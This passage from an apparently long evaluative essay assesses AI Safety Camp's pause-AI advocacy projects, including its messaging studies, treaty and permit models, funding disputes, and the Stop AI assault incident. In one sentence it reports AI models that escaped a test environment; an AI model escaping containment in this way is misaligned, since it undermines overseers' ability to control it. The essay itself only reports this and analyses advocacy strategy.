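These results may not apply to Congress. A member of the US House of Representatives represents about 760,000 people, compared with about 90,000 for a member of Michigan's lower house and fewer than 4,000 for a member of New Hampshire's. The team advised people to focus on legislators who have small constituencies or are undecided. It acknowledged that there was little good research on the effect of messages at the federal level, and that one dissertation testing what makes messages more effective had found mostly no effects.

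For Congress, the team relied largely on surveys of staff. Williams writes in the report's summary that in 70% of offices, fewer than 50 personal messages were enough to get an undecided member to take the requested action. Later in the report, Williams claims only that this many messages would get an office to consider the action. The weaker claim is more believable, but it is still based on what staff said they would do, not on how members voted.

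The practical advice is more useful. Pre-written form letters make up as much as 90% of the messages that congressional offices receive, and the team thought they might even do harm. It recommended short personal messages with a single request, preferably naming a bill. It also advised people to send them within the same week, because about two-thirds of offices count their messages weekly and the reports often cover only the most common topics. A companion post, *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, explains how offices sort and record messages, so that campaigners can see where one might get lost.

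The team's argument that messages to legislators would lead to safer AI depends on several steps. Legislators have to care what voters think, learn their views from the messages and act on them. The law they pass then has to reduce the risk from AI. Williams cited evidence for the early steps but said that defending the last one was largely beyond the scope of the report. The polls cited in the report showed that most Americans wanted more regulation, which does not mean that they wanted a pause.

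Despite these gaps, readers can trace most of the claims to a study or survey and dispute them. This is a good result for a project that Ellen had thought was only just worth accepting. The report also filled a gap, since the AI policy groups that the team spoke to were not focusing on messages from voters at the time, and most were neutral or positive about the idea. The team planned a second report on how to apply its findings to AI, and a website to help people write to their representatives.

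### Growth plans, flyers and a law course

Three of the 10th edition's five Stop/Pause projects appear in the camp's published results. The PauseAI lobbying project and the proposal for enforcing a global pause are missing, and the proposal may never have found a lead.

Chris Gerrby's team of five was supposed to study how other movements had grown quickly and write an official strategy for increasing PauseAI's active membership within 6 to 12 months. The published summary is a single sentence saying that the team explored several ways to expand the movement. It does not include the strategy or any membership figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice was good, though PauseAI may have used it internally.

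The project did draw one team member, Manuela García Toro, further into this work. She led the project on the psychological risks of chatbots in the next edition.

The team that made short videos and tweets about AI companies reported more activity. It handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, talked to thousands of people, and gave presentations on current and future dangers of AI. Thousands of conversations is plausible, because a team that spoke to 2,000 people over 13 weeks, at three days a week, would average about 51 a day, which is realistic for short conversations in a busy place.

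This seems to have been the Stop AI video campaign that had lacked a lead. It originally aimed to show its ads to a million people a week, but the summary has no viewing figures. The campaign also planned to ask everyone who came to a call to bring three people to the next one. If fewer than one in three of those invitations worked, each round would bring in fewer people than the last, so the campaign would keep needing new viewers to grow. Call attendance would therefore have been more informative than the number of people who took a flyer.

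A few simple changes would have made the flyering much more useful as evidence. The team could have tossed a coin each day to choose between two versions of the flyer, put a different sign-up link on each, and counted how many people used each link. After three months, it would have known which version worked better and roughly how many hours it took to recruit one person. Other groups could then have compared flyering with phone calls or online ads.

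Marcel Mir Teijeiro's law course covers who is involved when organisations use AI in high-stakes sectors and how the law might divide responsibility among them. The theory is that companies will be less reckless if they know they must pay for harm. Lawyers could check whether the course describes the law accurately and whether its proposals would work. The team hopes it will inform policymakers, but that depends on who takes it, and the summary doesn't include the number of students.

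Ellen's legal project from the 9th edition is harder to assess. Ellen later cited a policy paper from that edition, presumably from this project, as an example of direct action that offers legal means of restricting AI companies. Such a paper could help someone bring a case, but it would have slowed a company only if a court acted on its arguments.

### A treaty model, permits and survey experiments

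In the 11th edition, several teams planned work that outsiders could test more directly. Will Petillo's team set out to build a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities such as public support affect each other over time. For example, more activists might attract more press coverage, which would bring in more activists and make politicians more willing to discuss a treaty to pause AI. The team planned to use the treaty as a way to work out what would have to happen before countries could cooperate and which roles different groups could play, without assuming that a treaty was the best option.

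The results of such a model can depend heavily on guesses. For example, a movement that loses 3% of its members each month will roughly double in three years if it recruits 5% a month, but shrink by about 30% if it recruits 2%. An activist would probably struggle to predict the recruitment rate. The model would be most useful for showing which numbers matter most, so that people could measure them. The team could also check whether it would have roughly predicted what happened with an existing agreement, such as a treaty on nuclear testing.

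Joel Christoph's project on permits for large training runs dealt with what governments would do after agreeing on limits. The plan was to simulate companies that could hide or misreport training runs, under different ways of allocating permits and different audit rules.

When monitoring is imperfect, a regulator has to balance deterring companies from hiding runs against penalizing honest companies by mistake. For example, if hiding a run is worth $100 million to a company and auditors catch only 10% of hidden runs, a company that cares only about profit will hide it unless the fine is more than $1 billion, assuming it keeps the gain even if caught. But if the auditors also wrongly accuse 1% of honest companies, a $1 billion fine costs each honest company an average of $10 million. Christoph planned to publish the code, which would let others change the assumptions and check whether the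 recommendations still held.

Ananthi Al Ramiah's project examined an objection to campaigns like the others in this group. Critics such as Anton Leicht warn that a mass movement for AI safety could backfire. It might look like a fake grassroots campaign paid for by wealthy donors, come under the control of politicians or funders, or make inconsistent demands. The team planned to study past movements, including those for car safety and net neutrality, to learn when public pressure works. It would then run survey experiments to find messages that increase demand for responsible use of AI without making the messenger less credible.

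Survey experiments are one of the better ways to test a campaign, because groups randomly assigned to see different messages should otherwise be similar, but they can be expensive. According to its donation page, AI Safety Camp received $15,000 from two donors for Stop/Pause projects, which would be $1,500 per project if ten shared it equally. At $1 per answer, a team could show each of two messages to 750 people. The team would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points, such as 50% support after one message and 57% after the other. Many real differences between messages are probably smaller.

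The answers people give just after reading a message also don't show whether they will remember it, write to a legislator or join a protest. The team could have learned more by asking participants to take a small action, such as signing up for information, and comparing how many did so after each message.

The writing and video projects had simpler goals. AI Safety Camp asked members of Ellen's writers' circle to have an idea for a long article, check their factual claims and include citations, so readers could check the articles themselves. Dr Waku's YouTube channel had a subscriber target, which is also easy to check, but many subscribers may already have been worried about AI.

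### Results from the 11th edition and plans for the 12th

The camp does not appear to have published collected results from the 11th edition, although individual teams may have released their own. According to LessWrong's index, the 10th edition's results came out on 5 September 2025, more than four months after it ended. The 11th ended in April 2026, so by early December its results were taking longer than the previous year's. Until the results appear, the plans for the treaty model, the permit simulation and the survey experiments show only that the organisers accepted projects with testable designs.

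The organisers hoped the 12th edition would include more work on slowing down AI. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, which would be plenty for a small simulation but not for a large survey. It is unclear how many of the new projects belong to the Stop/Pause group.

Some of the group's work is less neglected than it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting content creators to warn the public. At one event in Berkeley, people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining how AI could wipe out humanity. A new channel run by part-time volunteers would now have to compete with creators who already have an audience.

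SPAR, a more conventional programme, has also offered research on how to enforce a pause. One of its projects, with Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, was on how governments could monitor chip production if they agreed to halt AI development. The camp had advertised a similar project for its 10th edition while still looking for someone to lead the work.

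## The risks of hosting activism beside research

The campaigning projects could harm people outside AI Safety Camp, which a failed research project seldom does. Careless advocacy might discredit other safety work, and newcomers might mistake a contested view for a common one. A team that has settled on its conclusion might stop looking for mistakes. The camp might also lend its name to a group it can't control. In November 2025, while the camp was advertising a project for Stop AI, a co-founder of the group allegedly assaulted the project's lead. Press accounts give no sign that the camp contributed to the alleged assault, but the organisers do not appear to have explained what happened to the project.

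### Careless advocacy

In the January 2024 discussion of AI Safety Camp's funding, Peter Barnett wrote that three of the 9th edition's four campaigning projects seemed to be about communication, politics or advocacy. Barnett worried that they would make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". This worry came mainly from Ellen's recent posts on the limits of control, which Barnett did not think were careful or well thought through.

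Barnett did not object to advocacy itself, but wanted teams to study a campaign before running it. For example, a team could write a report on how lawyers and programmers might stop AI companies from using people's data, instead of trying to start what Barnett called "an underground coalition".

Ellen answered that each project was "carefully scoped". The legal project, for example, would rely on existing law. Ellen preferred narrow projects partly because of the concern Barnett had raised, and agreed that the posts had been a mistake. Barnett expected Ellen to be more careful but was still "fairly worried about advocacy done poorly".

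Ellen's answer is convincing for the project on limits for large AI models and the study of Congress, because people can ignore a weak report. It is less convincing for Luddite Pro, which planned to cover only current misuses of AI but aimed to spread its material on social media. Its narrow subject would not limit its audience, and a factual mistake that reached many people could embarrass others who work on AI safety.

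Studying a campaign before running it can turn an expected harm into an expected benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing two units of harm. Its expected result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Now suppose a study can predict with 80% accuracy whether the campaign would help, and the team goes ahead only if the prediction is favourable. The campaign then has a 48% chance of running and helping, and an 8% chance of running and doing harm, so the expected result is 0.48 − 0.16 = +0.32.

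If failure would do only half a unit of harm, the study raises the expected result from 0.40 to 0.44, which may not justify waiting a year for the next edition. Barnett's proposal therefore makes most sense for campaigns that could do serious damage. The camp has hosted studies of this kind, including the one on Congress, but did not require them before a campaign.

Votes on Ellen's later posts give some evidence about Barnett's more personal worry. In September 2025, Ellen published two posts on LessWrong as Remmelt. One, about opposition to AI among speakers at a conservative conference, scored 152 points, and the other, about Anthropic, scored 129. Four posts on evolution and the control of AI, published between July and October that year, scored between 2 and 17. Votes partly reflect interest in the topic, and some of Ellen's other posts on politics also scored low. But readers seem more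 willing to hear Ellen's criticism of AI companies than the theory that control is impossible.

That criticism creates a different problem for a camp that also hosts technical research. The post about Anthropic argued that the company's leading researchers had "acted as moderate accelerationists". Other teams at the camp build on Anthropic's methods, and some participants may hope to work there. In January 2025, a potential donor told Ellen that the stop/pause framework was polarising. Ellen asked whether the problem was the framework or how people carried it out. Ellen thinks tension arises when alignment researchers help the companies move faster.

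A camp can host both sides of this disagreement. The technical teams don't have to defend Ellen's view of Anthropic, and hearing it may be useful to someone deciding where to work. Hosting both would become a problem if participants felt they had to agree with an organiser to get advice or an introduction.

### How newcomers learn what is contested

Barnett worried that newcomers might not realise how fringe some views are. The same concern applies to the camp's project descriptions. AI Safety Camp told readers of the 11th edition's project page to "think for yourself", but applicants can do this well only if the descriptions are accurate about what researchers know.

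Stop AI's summary overstated the evidence by claiming that "research shows" why keeping a superintelligence safe would go beyond theoretical limits. The camp's own project on this question had announced no proof when its results came out two months earlier. Ellen, who had led that project and coordinated the Stop/Pause group, was well placed to notice the difference. Changing "research shows" to "some researchers argue" would have corrected the overstatement.

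Stop AI also reasoned that if no experiment can prove a superintelligence safe in advance and nobody can shut it down later, people must assume that the control problem is unsolvable. The first premise is true of almost any technology. No experiment can show that a bridge will stand forever, but engineers build bridges because they can inspect, repair or close them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that nobody could shut a superintelligence down.

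Even if both premises are true, they support caution but do not show that control is impossible. A newcomer could reasonably accept a ban as a precaution without noticing that accepting the summary also means accepting the much stronger claim that control is impossible.

Applicants would be better informed if the camp separated three questions: whether AI development should slow down, whether controlling advanced AI is impossible, and whether activists should break the law to stop AI development. Many people who favor a slowdown would answer no to the other two questions.

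The camp could also test Barnett's worry with a simple anonymous survey at the start and end of an edition. Participants would say what they think about each question and what share of AI safety researchers they believe would agree with them. If only people on the campaigning teams overestimated agreement more at the end than at the start, Barnett would probably be right.

### Campaigns that start with an answer

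A campaign needs a goal that its members agree on. If the same project also does research, the team may look only for evidence that helps the campaign, even though researchers need to be able to find out that they were wrong. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban is an extreme case, because the ban would stay in place whatever researchers later learned about safety.

Will Petillo's treaty model shows that campaigners can leave more questions open. According to AI Safety Camp's description, the team did not assume that a treaty was the best option. If they found that another step was more effective, they could say so and still give PauseAI and its allies useful advice.

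Part of Ellen's complaint about technical projects that assume large models are easy to make safe is similar. She thinks the assumption harms the community's reasoning. This is fair, since a team that studies how to monitor AI rarely asks whether monitoring could ever be enough. But such a team usually runs experiments that can fail in public, while a campaign's members may take a failure as a reason to try harder.

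Jonathan Kallay's project on consumer pressure was closed to rationalists and transhumanists, which showed how a campaign's terms can conflict with open inquiry. In the project's summary, Kallay asked whether protesting for bans was the only way to change how AI companies behave, so the project was a possible alternative to Stop AI's approach.

Such a rule is understandable, because a campaign is entitled to choose members who share its aims. A union, for example, would not ask managers to help plan a strike. Rationalists and transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, are also a small minority with unusual views about the future. A lead who wants to represent ordinary consumers might reasonably fear that the team would end up discussing those views instead.

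But Kallay had planned only the first step, the company scorecards, and left the participants to negotiate the rest. The rule therefore shut out likely critics before the team had decided what to do, when their objections would have been most useful. It also gave the team no information about what most people value, which a survey could have provided.

Other project leads asked for attitudes that matter to the work, which a rationalist could hold, and did not exclude anyone by group. For the outreach project, Finn wanted people who can listen well and believe that everyday people should have a say in where AI goes. For the writers' circle, Ellen asked members to care about the concerns of communities beyond "the AI risk crowd".

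Kallay could have done the same by asking applicants to accept the aim of serving most people's values. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen had asked for projects that are considerate of other communities' concerns about AI, and rationalists are one of those communities. A copy of the camp's page saved in March 2026 still included the exclusion. The camp should not let a lead exclude people for belonging to a group with different ideas, particularly when it tells every reader to think for themselves.

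### Stop AI and the camp's name

The camp listed Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as the lead of the Stop AI project. Hall had become the group's leader on 28 October 2025, four days before the camp published its projects. The project was looking for organisers to educate their local communities and mobilise them for nonviolent resistance.

Stop AI already used more confrontational tactics than PauseAI. According to PauseAI US, a separate organisation in the same movement, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. WIRED reported that police arrested protesters in February 2025 for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco.

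Hall said that on 16 November, after an argument about the wording for a demonstration, Kirchner demanded access to Stop AI's money. Hall refused, and Kirchner allegedly punched Hall several times in the head. By Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but had lost faith in nonviolence. Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment.

On 21 November, OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside. According to an internal message quoted by WIRED, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A senior member of the company's security team added that there was no sign of an active threat.

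In a public statement, Stop AI said it had kept Kirchner from the money, expelled Kirchner, told the police about its concerns and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. The group knew of no specific threat, but it could not find Kirchner and feared that Kirchner might be a danger to themself or others. It said it remained committed to nonviolence. In April, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Kirchner was still missing.

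Readers on the effective altruism and LessWrong forums disagreed about how well Stop AI had handled this. One thought it inappropriate to end the statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win" on a day when people feared an attack. Another praised the group for removing Kirchner, going to the police and publicly disavowing Kirchner's actions. These steps matter more than the slogan, and the camp should want the same from any organisation it works with.

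#### Did the project run?

It is unclear whether the project went ahead. Team applications closed on 23 November, two days after the lockdown, and the edition began on 10 January. A copy of the camp's page saved in March 2026 lists four projects under the heading about not building what people can't control, and Stop AI's is missing. The rest of the page still describes the November application period, so the omission does not look like part of a general update.

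The camp may have cancelled the project, or Hall may have withdrawn it or failed to find a team. A team could also have worked without a public listing. Ellen's posts on LessWrong up to June 2026 include a funding appeal and an announcement of the edition's closing online conference, but none has a title about what happened to the project. The organisers do not appear to have explained it elsewhere.

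On 5 December 2025, Ellen shared a magazine article about the incident and wrote about feeling responsible for not having seen that Kirchner might go so far. Ellen also mentioned being an adviser to Stop AI, and earlier friction in which Ellen and the organisers on the ground had pushed back.

#### What the episode says about the camp

The incident is not evidence that the camp made anyone violent. Kirchner was not the project's lead, and the alleged assault happened almost two months before the edition began. The camp had accepted a project from Hall, the alleged victim, who refused to hand over the money. One member's alleged violence also does not show that Stop AI's other organisers were insincere about nonviolence.

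It would also be unfair to expect the organisers to have predicted the assault. Ellen knew the group well and did not expect it. PauseAI US, which checks the signs at its protests and has volunteers sign a commitment to remain nonviolent and obey the law, had worked with Kirchner on a protest in February 2024.

But the camp had reason to ask about the legal risks. Stop AI's members had been arrested before the camp accepted the project, and a newcomer who helps to organise civil disobedience may not know how an arrest could affect a job or a visa. The public summary did not mention this. AI Safety Camp expects anyone leading a project that aims to stop AI to have overseen similar work, but the organisation behind the lead may also need to be checked.

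Ellen's two roles were a clearer problem. As coordinator of the camp's Stop/Pause projects, Ellen probably judged a proposal from Stop AI, a group Ellen also advised. The link was public, since AI Safety Camp's funding appeal had named Stop AI as one of the communities Ellen worked with. Knowing the group may have helped Ellen improve the plan, but an adviser has an interest in the group's success. Kralisch or someone outside the camp should have made the decision on the proposal.

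For future projects with outside groups, the camp could ask for written rules of conduct and agree in advance on what would end the project. It should also tell applicants promptly if a listed project is cancelled or changes. People who applied before 21 November had chosen the project without knowing about the alleged assault, and they needed a clear update before committing 140 hours.

#### Did it discredit anyone else?

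The incident affected people outside Stop AI. PauseAI US issued a statement saying that the two groups were completely separate. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* noted that the lockdown had raised questions about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used the case to criticise a much wider group.

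In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and then stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

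Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the two groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology. Lubrano also thought that it would be wrong to blame acts of violence on the existence of such groups and that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment.

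Both could be right, because frightening claims may affect a few vulnerable people badly, and a peaceful organisation may give others something useful to do with their fear. Two incidents can't show which effect is larger. Researchers would need to know how many people join these groups and how they behave compared with equally worried people who don't.

These cases support Barnett's general point that the public may judge one campaign group by what happens in another. They do not show that the camp's reputation suffered, and neither WIRED's report nor Goldman's article mentions the camp. Despite the publicity, calls to slow AI gained support over the following year.

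### Is slowing AI down still a fringe cause?

By late 2026, calling for a slowdown in AI was no longer a fringe position. The change had begun before the Stop AI project was public. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reported that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

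In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. Axios called the moment a "historic tipping point" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

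White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported in September that major developers had backed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging companies to slow down. Policymakers' reactions were mixed. In the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), foreign-policy experts assessed the companies' new commitments, which few would have done for a fringe idea.

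The campaign has also reached a mass audience. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which CAIS planned to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. Its supporters include online creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, though those subscribers do not necessarily agree with the statement, and anyone who follows several of the creators is counted more than once.

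One creator signed because of AI models that escaped a test environment, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. Team Human also cites a poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Respondents may not care much about the issue, but a view that most of them share is not fringe.

These groups want different things, however, and the differences matter for judging the camp:

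| Source of the demand | What it asks for | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools to slow automated AI research if necessary | It does not ask for a restriction yet |
| Team Human | A global slowdown, with no smarter-than-human AI for now | When scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| 2025 letter on superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
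| Stop AI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Never |

Researchers have worked out similar proposals in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, while keeping today's safe uses of AI available. One co-author is Peter Barnett, probably the same person who criticised the camp's campaigns in 2024. If so, he supports strong limits on AI and still thinks careless advocates can do harm.

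Of the demands in the table, only Stop AI's makes no allowance for researchers solving the problem. People can therefore support the others without accepting the uncontrollability thesis, and many who signed them presumably hope that someone will make advanced AI safe. Supporting these demands doesn't imply support for blocking doors either. PauseAI, for example, wants a pause but forbids its volunteers to break the law.

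Wider support doesn't guarantee that activist groups will have money. A commenter on PauseAI's appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, noted that PauseAI had funds only until October and asked what would happen to its volunteers' projects.

This shift makes one of Barnett's concerns less serious and another more serious. A team that calls for a slowdown is now much less likely to make AI safety researchers look crazy, since many people at the AI companies are calling for one too. But newcomers who see how popular a slowdown has become may assume that experts also believe control is impossible. The camp has more reason than it did in 2024 to tell them that these are separate questions.

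## How funders and applicants have responded

AI Safety Camp has lost some donations because of its openness, but it is hard to say how much. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Manifund, gave $1,000 to the 11th edition's appeal and named the Stop/Pause projects as one reason for not giving much more. Other people withheld money because they expected little from the research or distrusted Ellen's judgement. The camp's openness has also attracted donations, including some that donors reserved for campaigning.

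### The Long-Term Future Fund's refusal

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future, gave AI Safety Camp $85,000 in 2021 but later declined to fund it again. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and assessed the camp for the fund, explained why in a comment that a reader copied into the camp's January 2024 discussion.

Habryka looked mainly at the research leads and their teams for the coming edition, probably the 2023 one. Almost none of the leads or their research directions seemed exciting to Habryka, and the leads seemed much worse than in past years. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but found very few, and so recommended against a grant.

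This explanation doesn't mention activism, and if Habryka was assessing the 2023 edition, the camp's group of campaigning projects didn't exist yet.

Openness still played a part. Habryka gave the leads more weight because the camp was starting to rely on them more. Bushnaq recalled that established mentors proposed the projects in the 2022 edition, whereas many later leads were unknown in the field. A funder that judges a programme by its typical project will rate it lower for this change. On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, Linsefors argued that the same openness produced both the few projects Habryka liked and the many he didn't.

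Later results from the 2023 edition give this argument some support. One team, which worked on policy proposals for high-risk AI and probably became AI Standards Lab, went on to receive $594,000 in grants. That is 43% of the roughly $1.4 million that the camp counts for projects from all its editions. Habryka may have considered this team one of the promising few. If so, funding only those few would have been better than funding none, but the team's success doesn't show that the others deserved money.

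Linsefors also pointed out that the refusal came when money for AI safety had become scarce. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed in late 2022. The shortage may have contributed to the refusal, since a fund with less money has to reject some programmes it would once have supported, but Habryka also thought that the camp had got worse.

### Objections to Ellen

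A year after that discussion, the objections were more personal. On 21 January 2025, Ellen, posting as Remmelt, linked to the 11th edition's fundraising appeal on LessWrong. The appeal had raised about $6,000 and would fail unless it reached $15,000 by 1 February.

One former participant, who had somewhat enjoyed the camp, declined to support it because of Ellen's activism, including campaigns against AI art. This person valued technical safety research but thought the activism probably made the camp harmful overall.

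Habryka thought it was reasonable to want to stop AI, but gave as the main reason for not supporting the camp that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end". Otherwise, Habryka would have considered filling the funding gap personally. Habryka also guessed that it would be slightly better if the camp closed and someone else started a similar programme.

Ellen asked for specifics, and wondered whether the problem was the intensity of Ellen's messages on Twitter or the claim that AGI can't be controlled. Habryka answered that Ellen kept making "incomprehensible arguments" with great confidence and reacted badly when people explained what was wrong with them, and that messaging had nothing to do with it. Ellen replied that it would be interesting to see Habryka's response once someone had put a core part of the argument into mathematics. The team working on that mathematics does not appear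 to have published a proof.

Ellen also complained that people on the forum had several times sidelined someone with unpopular ideas "without much care". This complaint is fair about the first comment, which gave no reasons, but less fair about the whole dispute, since Bushnaq and Quintin Pope had spent a lot of time on the argument before giving up.

Habryka objected to who runs the camp rather than to which projects it accepts, so a stricter policy on projects would not have resolved the objection. Habryka thought it mattered who could shape a community's culture, and said that many people near the camp believed it had got worse. Bushnaq, who knew the camps well, had not heard this but took it seriously and asked for details. Bushnaq considered the 2022 camp excellent, saw no sign that Ellen had become more of a crank since then, and preferred supporting the camp again to hoping that something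 better would replace it.

In Effective Altruism Forum comments collected in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*, Linsefors accepted that Ellen's image was making it harder to get funding, but wrote that there would be no camp without Ellen. Other organisers had come and gone, and Linsefors estimated that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of ending each year.

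Ellen also did most of the fundraising. Linsefors had stopped applying for grants after several bad experiences, including one in 2021 when the LTFF agreed to pay a colleague's salary at another organisation but not Linsefors's. Kralisch was still new, so the camp depended on Ellen to ask for money from donors who might object to Ellen. Having Kralisch or an outside adviser speak to those donors would be an easy way to reduce the problem.

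Another commenter on the forum thought paying Ellen's salary was "a difficult ask" for any donor who cared about appearances. Linsefors answered that such donors could give anonymously. The camp had already received anonymous gifts from people who did not want to be associated with it, so public donor lists may understate its support. Anonymity would not help with Habryka's objection, though, because Habryka criticised Ellen openly and was worried about the camp itself.

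### Donors who watch other donors

One funder's refusal can lead others to decline. In January 2024, Thomas Kwa estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. A year later, Chen was "quite confused" about why other donors weren't more excited, and admitted to relying mostly on what other people had written. A donor named Jason had the same doubt and offered $500 if others together gave about 30 times as much.

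It makes sense to learn from other people's decisions only if they decided independently. Suppose a donor thinks the camp is equally likely to be good or bad value, and that a funder would reject a good camp 40% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. After one refusal, the chance that the camp is good falls to 33%. After two independent refusals, it falls to 20%. But if the second funder only copied the first, the chance should stay at 33%.

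Bushnaq thought each fundraiser went roughly the same way, with alumni praising the camp, people noticing that the usual donors weren't paying for it, Habryka criticising it, and an argument following. By Bushnaq's account, which came partly from Linsefors, funders had been sceptical from the start. Before the first edition, most people had told the organisers that nobody needed a training programme in AI safety. Ellen's later views and the Stop/Pause projects can't explain that early scepticism.

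### Who still gave money

The camp's best-known endorsement comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and recommends charities to donors. Mowshowitz wrote that the camp was, by all accounts, "the gold standard for this type of thing", so the judgement relied on other people's reports. Mowshowitz would start with the camp when choosing a programme that brings new people into the field. The camp dated the quotation to November 2024 in one appeal and November 2025 in the next, so Mowshowitz may have repeated the recommendation, or the camp may have got one date wrong.

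In the year before its appeal for the 11th edition, the camp raised $65,500 on Manifund and $7,500 from other private donors. It also received $30,000 from people who make smaller grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The SFF did not give the camp a main grant, although its feedback included praise from one person who was "a big believer in this project". The SFF explained that about 100 projects were competing for its money, and that funding had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the rationalist community.

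The 11th edition's appeal raised $45,115 on Manifund, about 31% less than the previous one. According to the budget, this was enough to run 25 projects but not to pay a third organiser, which required $70,000. The $300,000 goal would also have covered stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. The shortfall affected participants most, since stipends made up about three-quarters of the full budget.

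The 12 donors who commented on the page gave $8,760, or about a fifth of the money. Most of them were former participants who wrote about how the camp had helped their careers or how little it cost to run. Linsefors estimates that it costs between $600 and $3,000 per participant. Hardly anyone besides Ariel Gil mentioned the camp's range of projects as a reason for giving. The people who gave the other four-fifths left no comment, so the page doesn't show what they thought of the camp's openness.

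The camp presents its openness as a reason to donate. In its appeal for the 11th edition, it suggested that funders who were unsure how to approach alignment, or thought researchers wouldn't solve it in time, might value the variety. The SFF seems to be such a funder, though it supported a project rather than the camp. It gave two grants, of $170,000 and $135,000, for work on the uncontrollability thesis. Together they make up 22% of the money that the camp's projects are known to have received.

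The SFF later offered to match donations to the camp dollar for dollar, up to $110,000. The camp had already hosted campaigning projects in two editions, so these projects did not deter the fund. The match was weaker support than an outright grant of the same size, because the SFF would pay only if other people gave first. According to the camp's donation page, the fund would otherwise have kept the money for a while and then spent it elsewhere.

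Donors were slow to use the match. In late January 2026, Ellen's appeal for the 12th edition had raised nothing on Manifund, and the SFF had $90,000 left to match. In a later version of the appeal, AI Safety Camp gave the remaining amount as $50,000. If donations account for the difference, people gave $40,000 and the SFF added the same amount. The total of $80,000 is almost two-thirds of the $126,000 the camp wanted for the 12th edition's basic costs. The camp opened team applications for that edition in November, so it presumably found enough money to go ahead.

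### Gifts for one part of the camp

In January 2025, the camp's organisers offered donors of more than $15,000 the option to earmark their gift for an area such as interpretability or Stop/Pause organising. They later lowered the minimum to $5,000.

The 11th edition's donation page listed $20,000 in gifts. Two donors gave $15,000 of this for Stop/Pause projects, and a third gave $5,000 for the organisers to use as they liked. Nobody earmarked money for technical research. The camp's openness to Stop/Pause projects clearly attracted the first two donors, but two people are too few to show that it attracts more money than it loses.

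Earmarking gives donors less control than it seems to. Suppose the organisers have $60,000 and plan to spend $40,000 on research and $20,000 on campaigns. A donor who dislikes campaigns gives another $15,000 for research only. The organisers could spend this gift on research and move $15,000 of their own money from research to campaigns. Research would still get $40,000, while campaigns would get $35,000 instead of $20,000, so the gift would have increased only campaign spending even though the organisers kept their promise.

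A gift earmarked for one area is sure to change the mix of what gets funded only if it exceeds what the organisers would have spent on that area anyway. The $15,000 given for Stop/Pause projects probably did. The 12th edition limited each project to $1,000 for tools and computing, so ten projects would use at most $10,000, and the gifts would have raised their budget by at least half.

The SFF's match partly balances such gifts. The camp said it would spend the matching money on stipends for people in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 salary increase. If the SFF matched the full $20,000, 37.5% of the $40,000 total would be reserved for Stop/Pause projects, which made up about 37% of the edition.

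Over several editions, though, earmarked gifts could change what the camp does. Ellen can accept Stop/Pause projects without the other organisers' approval, and would have more time and money to develop them if donors kept funding that area. Technical research could also grow if its supporters earmarked their gifts. The $5,000 minimum limits this influence to a few large donors. Of the 12 people who donated and commented on the Manifund page, only Bushnaq gave enough to qualify.

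The camp could limit this influence by choosing projects before it offers them to donors and publishing how much each area received. But earmarking a gift for research can't fully separate it from Ellen's work, because she also handles logistics for the research projects. A donor who thinks Ellen should not help run the camp would therefore have little reason to be satisfied with earmarking a gift for interpretability.

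### Does Ellen's reputation deter applicants?

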